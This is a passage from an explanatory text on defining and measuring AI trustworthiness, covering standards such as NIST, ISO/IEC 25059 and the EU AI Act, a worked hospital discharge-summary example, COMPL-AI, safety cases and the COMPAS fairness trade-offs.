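| Transparency | – | Accountable and transparent | Transparency | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountability (in a separate box) | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Accountability |
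| Privacy | – | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | Privacy and data governance |
| Fairness | Objectivity (nearest) | Fair, with harmful bias managed | – | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Human control | – | – | Controllability (nearest) | Human agency and oversight |
| Society and environment | – | – | – | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Other | – | – | Authenticity, availability, integrity, quality, usability | – |

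Only safety and accountability appear by name in the main items of all four lists. An organisation may still discuss an idea marked with a dash. For example, NIST's framework discusses human oversight at some length but does not make it a characteristic. The ISO/IEC list is explicitly a set of examples. It covers systems and services in general, which may be why it includes usability and authenticity but not fairness.

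The lists also group characteristics so differently that counting items is pointless. The 2019 plan lists accuracy, reliability, safety and security as four characteristics, while the EU guidelines combine them into one requirement. A vendor's claim to satisfy "six of the seven" is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which seven requirements the vendor means.

### One word, several meanings

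Two lists may use the same word with different meanings. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which NIST's framework follows here, reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The EU expert group calls a system reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations, which is close to what the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls robustness. If the stated conditions cover only short, neatly typed records, an assistant that never fails on those but fails on long, messy ones could be reliable under the ISO/IEC definition but not under the EU group's.

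Psychologists use "reliability" in yet another sense, to mean the consistency of a measurement, such as the agreement between two reviewers. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since an assistant can write the same wrong dose every time.

Definitions of transparency also differ. The EU expert group includes explainability in transparency. NIST's framework separates them and adds interpretability. In that framework, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. A company that publishes full documentation for a model nobody can explain has made some progress towards transparency under both definitions, but the missing explanation counts against its transparency only under the EU group's definition.

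### When characteristics conflict

NIST's framework says that a developer may have to give up some of one characteristic to get more of another, as when accuracy conflicts with interpretability or interpretability with privacy. It also notes that when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects fairness. For example, if a hospital strips identifying details from the records used to train the assistant, the summaries for patients with rare diseases may be worse than other people's. The assistant has few such records to learn from, and they lose the most detail because unusual details are more likely to identify someone.

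Checking for fairness can also reduce privacy. To find out whether the assistant makes more mistakes for one ethnic group, the hospital has to link drafts to patients' ethnicity.

Many of these conflicts are practical and may shrink as the technology improves, but others arise from the definitions themselves. An assistant that declines to draft a summary when the record contradicts itself is arguably being safe, but the doctor who needed the draft will find it unreliable. The hospital could avoid the conflict by redefining reliability so that a sensible refusal doesn't count as a failure, though it would then lose track of how often doctors have to write summaries from scratch. It seems better to count these refusals against reliability and in favour of safety, and let whoever sets the pass marks decide how many are acceptable.

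### Properties and perceptions

Asking doctors whether the assistant they use is reliable would measure their trust in it rather than its reliability. If one version makes frequent, clumsy mistakes and the next makes fewer but more plausible ones, the doctors will probably trust the second version more, with some reason. But they may also check its drafts less carefully, so that more mistakes reach family doctors than before.

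Perceptions are still worth measuring, as long as the hospital gives them their own name. Some concepts are inherently about perception. Wallach and colleagues mention systems that cause their users to feel harmed, and that would be hard to measure without asking users.

ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Requiring verification is useful, but expectations are a matter of perception, so the definition doesn't clearly separate a system's trustworthiness from how people perceive it. Under a literal reading, a vendor could make a product more trustworthy by persuading customers to expect less of it.

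According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a law firm's summary, the first draft of the framework sorted the characteristics of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics, which depend on how people use and perceive a system, and guiding principles. NIST dropped these classes in the second draft, and the final version has a single list of seven characteristics. The single list is easier to use, but it presents "valid and reliable" and "explainable and interpretable" as the same sort of thing. A tester can learn a lot about accuracy by running the software alone, but an explanation works only if somebody understands it.

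### What "reliable" means for a discharge summary

ISO/IEC defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time, under given conditions. The hospital can begin with this definition to see what it still has to specify, namely the item, what counts as a failure, the length of time and the conditions.

The item could be the assistant's draft or the summary that the doctor signs. The signed summary matters more to the patient, but its quality depends on how carefully the doctor checks the draft, which varies by doctor and time of day. The hospital chooses the draft because it wants to know how much checking the drafts need. Another hospital could reasonably choose the signed summary, but then the two hospitals' scores would not be comparable.

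The hospital defines the conditions as adult patients leaving its general medical wards, at any hour, with records of any length. It excludes children and maternity patients, whose summaries contain different things. It sets the time as a calendar month, which is long enough to include nights, weekends and the occasional software update.

Failure is the hardest part. After talking to the ward doctors, pharmacists, family doctors and patients, the hospital settles on four indicators.

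| Indicator | Counts as a failure | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The draft gives a dose, date or test result that differs from the record | The draft uses another name for the same drug |
| Omission | The draft leaves out a changed medicine, a test result still to come or a follow-up appointment | The draft leaves out a normal result that calls for no action |
| Invention | The draft mentions a symptom, diagnosis or treatment that appears nowhere in the record | The draft puts the record into plainer words |
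| No draft in time | No draft reaches the doctor before the patient is ready to leave | The hospital's record system is down |

The table does not include the engineer's idea that the same record should always produce the same draft, because two drafts can differ in wording and both be good. If they differ on an important fact, at least one usually contains a contradiction, an omission or an invention, so the table already covers most of the engineer's concern.

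The hospital also has to combine the indicators. Adding them up, as in the example of demeaning text, would make a draft with two missing appointments look worse than a draft with one tenfold overdose. The hospital instead decides to record whether each draft has any failure, and to report each indicator separately as well. This is still crude, because an overdose counts the same as a missing appointment, but the separate counts make dangerous failures easier to find.

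Version 1.0 of the definition then reads: *the assistant is reliable to the extent that, over a calendar month, adults leaving the general medical wards have drafts that arrive in time and contain no contradiction, omission or invention.*

Under this definition, if a nurse records the wrong allergy and the assistant copies it, the assistant has not failed. The hospital accepts this because it is judging the assistant, not its whole record-keeping system, but a patient who reads that the assistant is "reliable" could easily think the summary is true.

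The definition also deliberately leaves open how many failures are acceptable, which records to test on and who should mark them.

### Version numbers and a record of changes

Six months later, family doctors complain that the summaries don't mention allergies discovered during the hospital stay. The hospital agrees that a missing allergy should count as an omission. It now has to make sure nobody confuses scores under the old definition with scores under the new one.

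Changes to a definition are usually tracked with version numbers. One workable rule is to change the number after the point when the hospital can still re-score old results under the new definition, and the number before the point when it can't. Adding allergies makes version 1.1, since the hospital still has the old drafts and records on file. Every published score should include the version number of the definition used.

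NIST numbers its documents in more than one way. Its Privacy Framework went from version 1.0 to 1.1 on 8 December 2026, when NIST finalised an update meant to help organisations use it alongside the Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2026). *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, has the edition year in its number instead. The 2025 edition was AI 100-2 E2025, and the latest draft is SP 2400-102 E2026 (Hamin, 2026). The year shows which edition is newer but not how much has changed. This matters because the taxonomy's definitions are meant to give other standards a common language, so a change in one definition can spread to those standards.

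A definition also needs a record of changes, because a version number doesn't show what changed. NIST listed the changes when it drafted version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework. One was that language about critical infrastructure now addressed organisations around the world, which changed who the document was for. A reader comparing only the technical parts could miss that. For a definition that produces scores, each entry should give the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change and whether old scores remain comparable. The hospital's entry would say that omissions now include new allergies, that family doctors asked for this, and that anyone comparing scores across the change must re-score the old drafts.

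A definition can also go out of date even if nobody edits it. If the hospital starts using the assistant on its maternity wards, scores based on version 1.1 will no longer cover all of the assistant's work.

### Re-scoring old results

Suppose the hospital marks 500 drafts in the spring under version 1.0 of the definition and finds failures in 40 of them (8%). In the autumn it installs a new version of the assistant, marks 500 drafts under version 1.1, which is stricter, and finds failures in 45 (9%). The higher rate doesn't show that the assistant got worse, because the stricter definition could account for the increase.

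The fairest comparison would run both versions of the assistant on the same new records. That may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old version. The next best option is to go back to the spring drafts and look for missing allergies. Say that this turns up another 25 drafts with failures, and that 10 of the 45 autumn failures are there only because of a missing allergy. The figures, which are invented, would then look like this:

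| Drafts with a failure | Definition 1.0 | Definition 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant, 500 spring drafts | 40 (8%) | 65 (13%) |
| New assistant, 500 autumn drafts | 35 (7%) | 45 (9%) |

The new assistant does better under either definition. The apparent decline came from comparing the top left of the table with the bottom right. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the spring and autumn patients were different people.

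Re-scoring of this kind keeps a series of results comparable. The re-scored results are weaker evidence for choosing between products, because the hospital, like the chatbot testers, changed its definition after seeing results. Family doctors' complaints prompted the change, so the hospital probably did not tailor it to the scores, though a supplier might still suspect that it did.

The hospital can re-score only if it has kept the drafts, the records as they stood at the time and the marks for each indicator, because it cannot re-score from a stored total of 8%. Sometimes even complete files are not enough. If the hospital decided that a reliable draft must also take a doctor less than five minutes to correct, it could not re-score the spring drafts, because nobody timed the corrections. It would have to call the new definition 2.0 and start a new series.

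### From AI to SI

The US government recently did the opposite of the hospital, changing a name while keeping the definition behind it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order applies to official correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, and agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

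Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations about a week earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to the article, the first received 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation. Stanciuc writes that the White House justified the change in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) by saying the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

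The legal definition did not change, so for now SI means whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition, published by GovInfo in the US Code, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It includes the discharge-summary assistant and probably software that recommends films. Researchers mostly use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds human abilities. A reader who knows only the research meaning could badly misread a federal document about the safety of "SI systems".

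Because the definition stayed the same, nobody has to re-score anything. The remaining problems are smaller and mostly clerical. Dickey expects that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, with "SI" in federal documents and "AI" in statutes, state laws and contracts. Some documents already mix the two. The abstract of Hamin's draft refers to "SI systems", but its keywords still include "artificial intelligence", so a search for either term alone may miss something. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), keeps its original publication date, although its title dates from 2026. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, uses the new term in a framework for bank examiners and attaches its own lexicon.

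A new definition would matter much more than a new name. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit proposed legislative language on a federal definition of super intelligence and on possible changes to existing laws that mention AI. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. Any proposal would change the law only if Congress enacted it.

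If Congress adopted a narrower definition, such as one limited to the most capable systems, rules written for "SI" could stop applying to a discharge-summary assistant without anyone editing them. Anyone who writes requirements for "SI systems" can guard against this by quoting the definition they mean or citing the section of the US Code and the date.

### NIST's framework from 1.0 to 2.0

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, described it as the successor to the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, and asked for public comment. The name changed because of the September order. The jump to 2.0 suggests larger changes, but readers can't tell from the name or number what NIST has done to the seven characteristics.

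An illustration with the announcement shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, the same four functions as in version 1.0. These functions describe what an organisation should do about risk. Version 1.0 lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI separately, so NIST could rewrite that list and still keep all four functions.

In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to eliminate references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of these is among the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The closest is "fair, with harmful bias managed", which version 1.0 explains partly in terms of equality and equity.

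The recommendation's effect on measurement depends on which references are removed. Version 1.0 also includes advice that organisations prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. Deleting that passage would change the staffing advice but none of the characteristics. If "equity" were deleted from the explanation of fairness, however, the meaning of fairness would change even if the heading stayed the same. A company that had scored its system against the old explanation could then keep reporting a "fairness" score that no longer matched the document it cited.

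The December text is also only a draft. NIST reorganised the characteristics between the first and second drafts of version 1.0, and it may do so again after reading the comments. Until NIST publishes a final version, an organisation that builds on the seven characteristics should cite version 1.0 as their source and keep a copy of it.

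## Writing requirements that can be tested

Version 1.1 of the hospital's definition of a reliable assistant does not specify how many failures are acceptable or how to look for them. The hospital decides both when it writes requirements, and it helps to start by considering who a bad draft could hurt.

### From harms to requirements

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the people affected, including those who never use the system.
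2. Describe the conditions in which people will use it.
3. List the harms that could follow under those conditions.
4. Derive from each harm something the system must do or must not do.
5. Record which harm each requirement answers and which test will check it.

The second step is easy to rush. When the hospital's team visits the wards, it learns that staff record known allergies in a dedicated field, but nurses who discover an allergy during a patient's stay often type it only into the notes. A requirement that covered only the field would miss the omissions that family doctors had complained about.

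The team's record might begin like this:

| Harm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A family doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic | The draft names every recorded allergy | Pharmacists compare drafts with records |
| A patient goes back to an old dose after leaving hospital | The draft gives the new dose of every changed medicine | Pharmacists compare drafts with the final prescription chart |
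| Nobody acts on a biopsy result that arrives after the patient has gone home | The draft lists every test result still to come | Software compares drafts with the laboratory's list of unfinished tests |
| An invented diagnosis stays in a patient's file for years | The draft contains no diagnosis that is absent from the record | Doctors trace each diagnosis back to the record |

The table shows which harms still lack a requirement. It also shows any requirement that has no harm beside it, which is either unnecessary or a sign that the team has overlooked a harm. Suppose the supplier suggests limiting drafts to 500 words. Nothing in the table calls for a limit, but a family doctor points out that she would never find an allergy on page nine. Her objection matters because an assistant could meet the allergy requirement by pasting the whole record into every draft. The team keeps the limit and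 adds the harm it prevents, which is a doctor missing an allergy because the draft is too long.

Some harms, such as those from a wrongly recorded allergy, call for a requirement on the staff who keep the records, not on the assistant.

### A template with six slots

"The draft names every recorded allergy" is still too loose to test. The team fills in six slots to make it precise.

| Slot | What it settles | The hospital's entry |
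|---|---|---|
| Conditions | When the requirement applies | Ordinary use at any hour, with records of any length |
| Population | Which cases count | Drafts for adults leaving the general medical wards who have at least one allergy in the allergy field or the notes, unless a doctor has since ruled it out |
| Behaviour | What the system must do | Name every such allergy |
| Measure | What the tester calculates | The share of these drafts that leave out at least one allergy |
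| Pass mark | The value that counts as meeting the requirement | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Evidence | Who shows it, and how | Two pharmacists separately compare a random sample of drafts with the records, and a third settles any disagreement |

One testable requirement is that the assistant *omits a recorded allergy in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries*. The figure is illustrative, and showing that the rate is that low would require checking thousands of summaries.

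The short version leaves unclear whether the failure rate applies to all patients or only to those with an allergy. If one patient in five has an allergy, an assistant that omits an allergy in 1 of every 1,000 drafts overall does so in 1 of every 200 drafts for patients who have one. A supplier and a hospital could both quote "1 in 1,000" and differ by a factor of five on how many omissions it allows.

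The requirement leaves the design to the supplier, who could have ordinary software copy the allergy field into every draft, so the language model would only have to find allergies mentioned in the notes. If the hospital had instead required a more accurate model, it would have ruled out this cheap and probably very effective fix.

Software engineers have templates for writing requirements, such as EARS, Rupp's template and Volere. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) examines how well these templates capture the information in model cards and datasheets, where developers describe a model's intended use, limitations and biases. These documents are a sensible place to look for the conditions a requirement should specify.

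But a template can't prevent vague entries. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) describes preliminary work at Daimler Truck in which practitioners thought aloud while trying several techniques on explainability requirements. The requirements they wrote in structured natural language overlapped, mixed levels of detail and were hard to test. User feedback walkthroughs produced vague requirements that nobody could measure. Explainability is unusually hard to pin down, so requirements about allergies may well turn out better.

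### Goal-question-metric

A team can also go wrong by measuring whatever is easy to count. Many software measurement programmes failed because their objectives were poorly defined or missing, according to *Measurement Frameworks and Standards*. Victor Basili and colleagues at the University of Maryland developed the goal-question-metric method in response. A team sets a goal, refines it into questions it can answer with numbers, and only then identifies the metrics and data it needs to answer them.

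The goal has a fixed form. A keynote presentation from the research organisation Fraunhofer (2007) breaks it into an object, a purpose, a focus, a viewpoint and a context. For the hospital, the goal could be to analyse the assistant's drafts (object) for the purpose of evaluation, with respect to missing allergies (focus), from the point of view of the family doctor, in the context of the general medical wards. Three questions follow from it:

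- How often does a draft leave out a recorded allergy? The metric is the share of drafts with an omission.
- Does it matter where staff recorded the allergy? The metric is the same share, calculated separately for the allergy field and the notes.
- How often does the ward doctor catch the omission? The metric is the share of omissions that the doctor corrects before signing.

The method gives the hospital a reason for each number it collects. It also helps the hospital read the results, since *Goal/Question/Metric Paradigm* describes it as a mechanism for "defining and interpreting" goals. If omissions are common only in the notes, the hospital knows which question that answers and what to ask the supplier to fix. The viewpoint also matters, because a ward manager with the same drafts might care mostly about the minutes doctors spend correcting them.

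A well-chosen question can still lead to a metric with the wrong mathematical properties. Briand, Morasca and Basili therefore extended the method so that researchers state in advance which properties a measure should have. The hospital might expect its measure never to improve when a draft omits another allergy. The share of drafts with at least one omission meets this condition, but it stays the same when a draft that already omits one allergy omits a second. If the hospital wants its measure to reflect the second omission, it should count missing allergies instead of drafts.

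Goal-question-metric has no step for setting a pass mark, so it produces measurements rather than requirements. It also can't reveal goals the team has missed.

### Checking for gaps with ISO/IEC 25059

Comparing requirements against a published list of characteristics can help people find goals they forgot. This is one stated use of ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a quality model for AI systems that extends an older family of standards for ordinary software.

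The standard keeps the characteristics of ordinary software quality and adds several for AI, including user controllability, transparency, robustness and intervenability, which is the degree to which an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm. The hospital's table has no requirement for intervenability. If an update made the assistant start inventing diagnoses at two in the morning, it would be unclear who could switch it off. The team adds a requirement that the night manager be able to stop all drafting within five minutes.

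ISO/IEC also changed how the model treats correctness. AI systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances, and the standard treats a certain error rate as expected. The hospital's pass mark is therefore a rate, whereas a requirement for ordinary software could be that the letter contains everything in the allergy field.

The model is a checklist whose items still have to be turned into finished requirements. For instance, it defines robustness as maintaining functional correctness "under any circumstances", which no test could establish, so someone has to decide which circumstances matter.

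ISO lists a second edition as under development, so contracts should cite the 2023 version for now. CEN, a European standards body, gives July 2027 as the publication date. CEN's draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, has nine characteristics of product quality with more than 40 sub-characteristics, and adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services.

### Requirements that appear late

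Research on machine learning projects gives reasons to doubt the five-step procedure's assumption that people can work out most of what they need before they build. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) studied a system that sorts citizens' proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform, which holds more than 60,000 of them. They reconstructed 15 months of work from 43 project documents and six interviews, and identified 95 requirements and criteria, of which the project team had written down only 38 (40%).

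The 40% combines two different results. By the study's counts, the team had written down 19 of the 33 requirements proper (58%), but only 19 of the 62 criteria for accepting the system or judging its success (31%). None of the 17 success criteria was in writing. One participant expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined it. Another noticed that the officials could not tell what a result meant from its F1 score, a common measure of classification performance.

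People discovered many requirements only when they saw the system's output or tried to connect it to something else. An official looking at a table of proposals the system had classified asked whether each could really have only one tag, since almost every proposal touches several policies. The product team expected three categories with a score for each, but received one category with three scores. The developers had run the model on graphics processors, then found that the production servers had none.

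Some of these cases are weaker evidence against planning than others. A phone call to the company that ran the servers would have revealed the missing processors, and a one-page specification would have prevented the mix-up over scores. The single tag is a better example of something people recognise only when they see it, although the official said the team had discussed multiple tags before. Ferreira and colleagues studied one project, and the first author was an engineer on it. They had no comparable project with early written requirements, so we don't know how many surprises would have remained.

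The study also shows a risk in the procedure's first step. Ferreira and colleagues found no substantive discussion of whether the classifier performed worse for some groups of citizens or some ways of writing, and no interviewee described checking the results with citizens.

Even excellent planning would leave two other difficulties. When a system learns its behaviour from data, no line of code guarantees that it will name an allergy. An update can change its behaviour unintentionally, so the hospital has to repeat the test for each new version. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) also point out in *COMPL-AI Framework* that language models have uses people may not foresee. If ward doctors start asking the assistant which antibiotic to prescribe, the hospital has no requirement that covers the answers. It can write one, or require the assistant to decline such questions and test that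 it does.

The hospital would probably do best to go through the five steps on paper, show a few dozen trial drafts to ward doctors and family doctors, and then repeat the steps. It should settle the requirements before the formal test, for the same reason that it fixes a definition for each round.

### An "appropriate level of accuracy"

Legislators often write duties that nobody can test as they stand. For example, Article 15(1) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". High-risk systems include those for listed uses in areas such as education and law enforcement, and certain products that need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices.

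*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) interprets "accuracy" here as performance in the broad sense, a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, rather than in the usual technical sense of the share of predictions that are correct. The technical sense would be a poor basis for a legal duty. If 2 moles in 1,000 were melanomas, an app that always answered "no melanoma" would be 99.8% accurate but useless.

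Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four choices that someone must make before the duty means anything definite. With the skin cancer app as the example, they are:

- which metrics to use, given that a missed melanoma is worse than a false alarm
- how to balance them, since an app that catches more melanomas will usually also send more healthy people to a dermatologist
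- how to measure them, including whether the test images represent the patients who will use the app
- where to set the threshold, which might be higher for an app that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups than for one that supplements visits to a family doctor

Each choice involves judging which harms are tolerable. The Act states a general behaviour but leaves the template's measure and pass mark blank. It partly fills the evidence slot by requiring providers to document and justify their metrics and to report expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups.

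The vagueness is deliberate, since EU product laws set out the required results and leave the technical detail to standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no uniform metric or threshold could work for everything from exam marking to cancer detection. That is a good defence of the wording as law, but the wording lets the provider choose the threshold, and in most cases the provider also assesses its own compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to focus on procedure and leave the hard choices to providers and, eventually, enforcement agencies.

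That standard is still a draft, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 partly because standards were missing. The rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

### What COMPL-AI could and could not translate

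In October 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried to fill the gap themselves. Their framework, COMPL-AI, translated the Act's duties into technical requirements for language models and attached benchmarks to them. The twelve models they tested, among them GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date, but the method is still instructive. The translation of the robustness duty went as follows:

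1. Article 15(1) asks for an appropriate level of robustness as well as accuracy.
2. The researchers placed this duty under one of the Act's ethical principles, "technical robustness and safety".
3. They restated it as a technical requirement called "robustness and predictability".
4. They chose benchmarks for it. One measured how far a model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test changed when the questions contained spelling mistakes, dialect or paraphrases. Others checked whether a model noticed small but crucial changes to a text, and whether its answers were consistent with each other.
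5. They put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90.
6. They averaged that with its 0.77 for resisting cyberattacks, which gave 0.83 for the whole principle.

The word "appropriate" no longer appears by the last step. COMPL-AI has no pass marks, so a score of 0.83 is neither a pass nor a fail. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledged that they could not use scores to judge compliance until official standards existed. They still concluded that none of the models fully complied, mainly because developers had disclosed too little about training and data.

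Averaging the scores with equal weights is also questionable, because a model's high score for tolerating spelling mistakes can offset a low score for resisting attacks. The stated justification is that the Act never ranks its requirements, but that doesn't make them interchangeable.

COMPL-AI tested the accuracy duty less well than the robustness duty. It used general tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and coding, which give some information about a model. But the Act ties accuracy to a system's intended purpose, and a coding test won't show whether an assistant leaves out allergies.

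Several duties and principles got no benchmark at all:

| Duty or principle | Why COMPL-AI had no benchmark |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | It concerns how people deploy a whole system, and COMPL-AI tested models alone |
| Explainability | No adequate tool existed to measure how well a language model's output can be explained |
| Corrigibility | It had no clear technical definition and depended on parts of the system outside the model |
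| Accountability | The Act mentions it as a principle but does not define it |

Corrigibility arguably did not belong on the list. The researchers took it from Article 7, which includes how easily an *outcome* can be corrected or reversed as one factor in deciding which uses count as high-risk. Whoever classifies the uses has to judge that, and a benchmark for models would not answer the question.

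Even where a benchmark existed, its results were not always useful. Every model got a perfect score for protecting users' privacy because the test could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. They all scored zero for traceability because none had a built-in watermark to mark its text as machine-made.

The official translation has been slower and has so far taken a different form. The European Commission asked the standards bodies for specifications on ten subjects, including accuracy. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, which covers how a provider runs its organisation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, each standard that the EU officially recognises will have an annex that maps legal duties to clauses. This annex is the official counterpart of the hospital's table of harms, requirements and tests, but it starts from duties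 instead of harms. By the same date, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to a code of practice.

### When a number is not enough

COMPL-AI could not turn accountability into a testable requirement, partly because accountability is a relationship between people. Someone has to answer to the patient when a draft causes harm, and no property of the software can make that happen. Even the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 lists accountability under security, next to authenticity and non-repudiation, which suggests the narrow sense of tracing an action to whoever took it, and again in a note on reducing ethical risks, beside fairness and respect for the rule of law.

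If the hospital measured the share of complaints that it answers within ten days, it could score 100% by sending every complainant a prompt but empty apology.

A process requirement is often better. It states what an organisation must do, and the evidence is a record that it did so. The hospital might write: *whenever someone reports an omission, a named pharmacist finds the cause within five working days, tells the patient's family doctor, and records what the hospital changed.* An auditor can check this by picking 20 reports and asking to see the files. The new quality management standard works similarly. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify.

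Process requirements are testable, but people can follow a process without achieving its purpose. A pharmacist, for example, could write "software error, supplier informed" in every file. The auditor should therefore also check whether the same kind of omission keeps happening, which again requires a number.

A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, can combine both kinds of evidence. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The hospital's main claim might be that omitted allergies will very rarely harm patients. The smaller claims would be that drafts seldom omit an allergy, that ward doctors catch most of the omissions, and that the hospital finds and fixes the causes of the rest. The pharmacists' comparison supports the first, observation of doctors at work the second, and the audited files the third.

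Writing the argument out exposes assumptions that are easy to miss when each requirement is stated separately. Suppose the assistant omits an allergy in 1 of every 1,000 drafts, and doctors catch three in four of the omissions in a training exercise. If they catch the same share in real use, 1 in 4,000 signed summaries will lack an allergy. But they will probably catch fewer, because the assistant probably fails most often on long, messy records, where a tired doctor is also likely to miss the allergy. If they catch only one in four, 3 in 4,000 signed summaries will lack an allergy.

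The reliability of a safety argument depends on who challenges it. The hospital or the supplier usually writes it, and both want the assistant to be used. The hospital should therefore give it to someone who is free to reject it, such as a pharmacist from another hospital, and ask that person to look for the omissions that doctors would miss.

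## Choosing metrics and pass marks

A precise requirement usually determines which metric to use. Suppose an employer uses software to pick promising job applicants. Recall is the share of strong applicants that the software picks, and precision is the share of its picks who are strong. An employer who is most concerned about missing a strong applicant needs high recall, while one with time for only five interviews needs high precision. The requirement "the software should find good people" is too vague to decide between recall and precision. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that test AI, also uses hiring to show that the metric depends on the objective.

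### Two meanings of a fair risk score

In 2016 a similar choice caused a public argument in the United States. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were only about half as likely as white ones to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

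ProPublica compared error rates, and Northpointe compared precision. An example with round numbers shows how both could be right. A classifier flags people as high risk in two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, compared with 200 in group B, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. In both groups, the classifier has a precision of 0.8 and misses 20% of the people who will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
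|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Missed (20% of these) | 100 | 40 |
| Caught | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in all (caught ÷ 0.8) | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms (flagged − caught) | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate (false alarms ÷ will not reoffend) | 20% | 5% |

A person who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to get a high-risk flag in group A as in group B, although the classifier has the same precision and miss rate in both.

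The general rule comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If *p* is the base rate, *PPV* the precision, *FNR* the share of true cases missed and *FPR* the false-positive rate, then

*FPR* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) / *PPV*] × (1 − *FNR*).

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Only the first factor differs, and it depends on the group's base rate, not on the classifier. So if two groups have different base rates, a classifier with the same precision and miss rate for both must have different false-positive rates. The only useful exception is a classifier that produces no false positives.

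The classifier's designers can equalise the false-positive rates if they give up something else. They could let group B's rate rise to 20%, but this would produce 160 false alarms and reduce precision in that group to 50%. Or they could keep precision at 80% and lower group A's rate to 5%, but the classifier would then miss 400 of the 500 people in group A who will reoffend.

Chouldechova analysed COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these base rates, equal precision and equal miss rates would give black defendants a false-positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also missed fewer of the black defendants who reoffended. Much of the gap that ProPublica found therefore followed from the base rates and the equal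 precision that Northpointe defended.

A similar result holds for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, 30% reoffend
- balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend get the same average score in both groups
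- balance for the negative class: people who will not reoffend get the same average score in both groups

They proved that a method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. It can come close to all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a judge's estimates would not help.

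The base rates may themselves be misleading. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, which is easier to observe than future crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A better definition of the outcome might reduce the conflict, but would remove it only if the base rates turned out to be equal.

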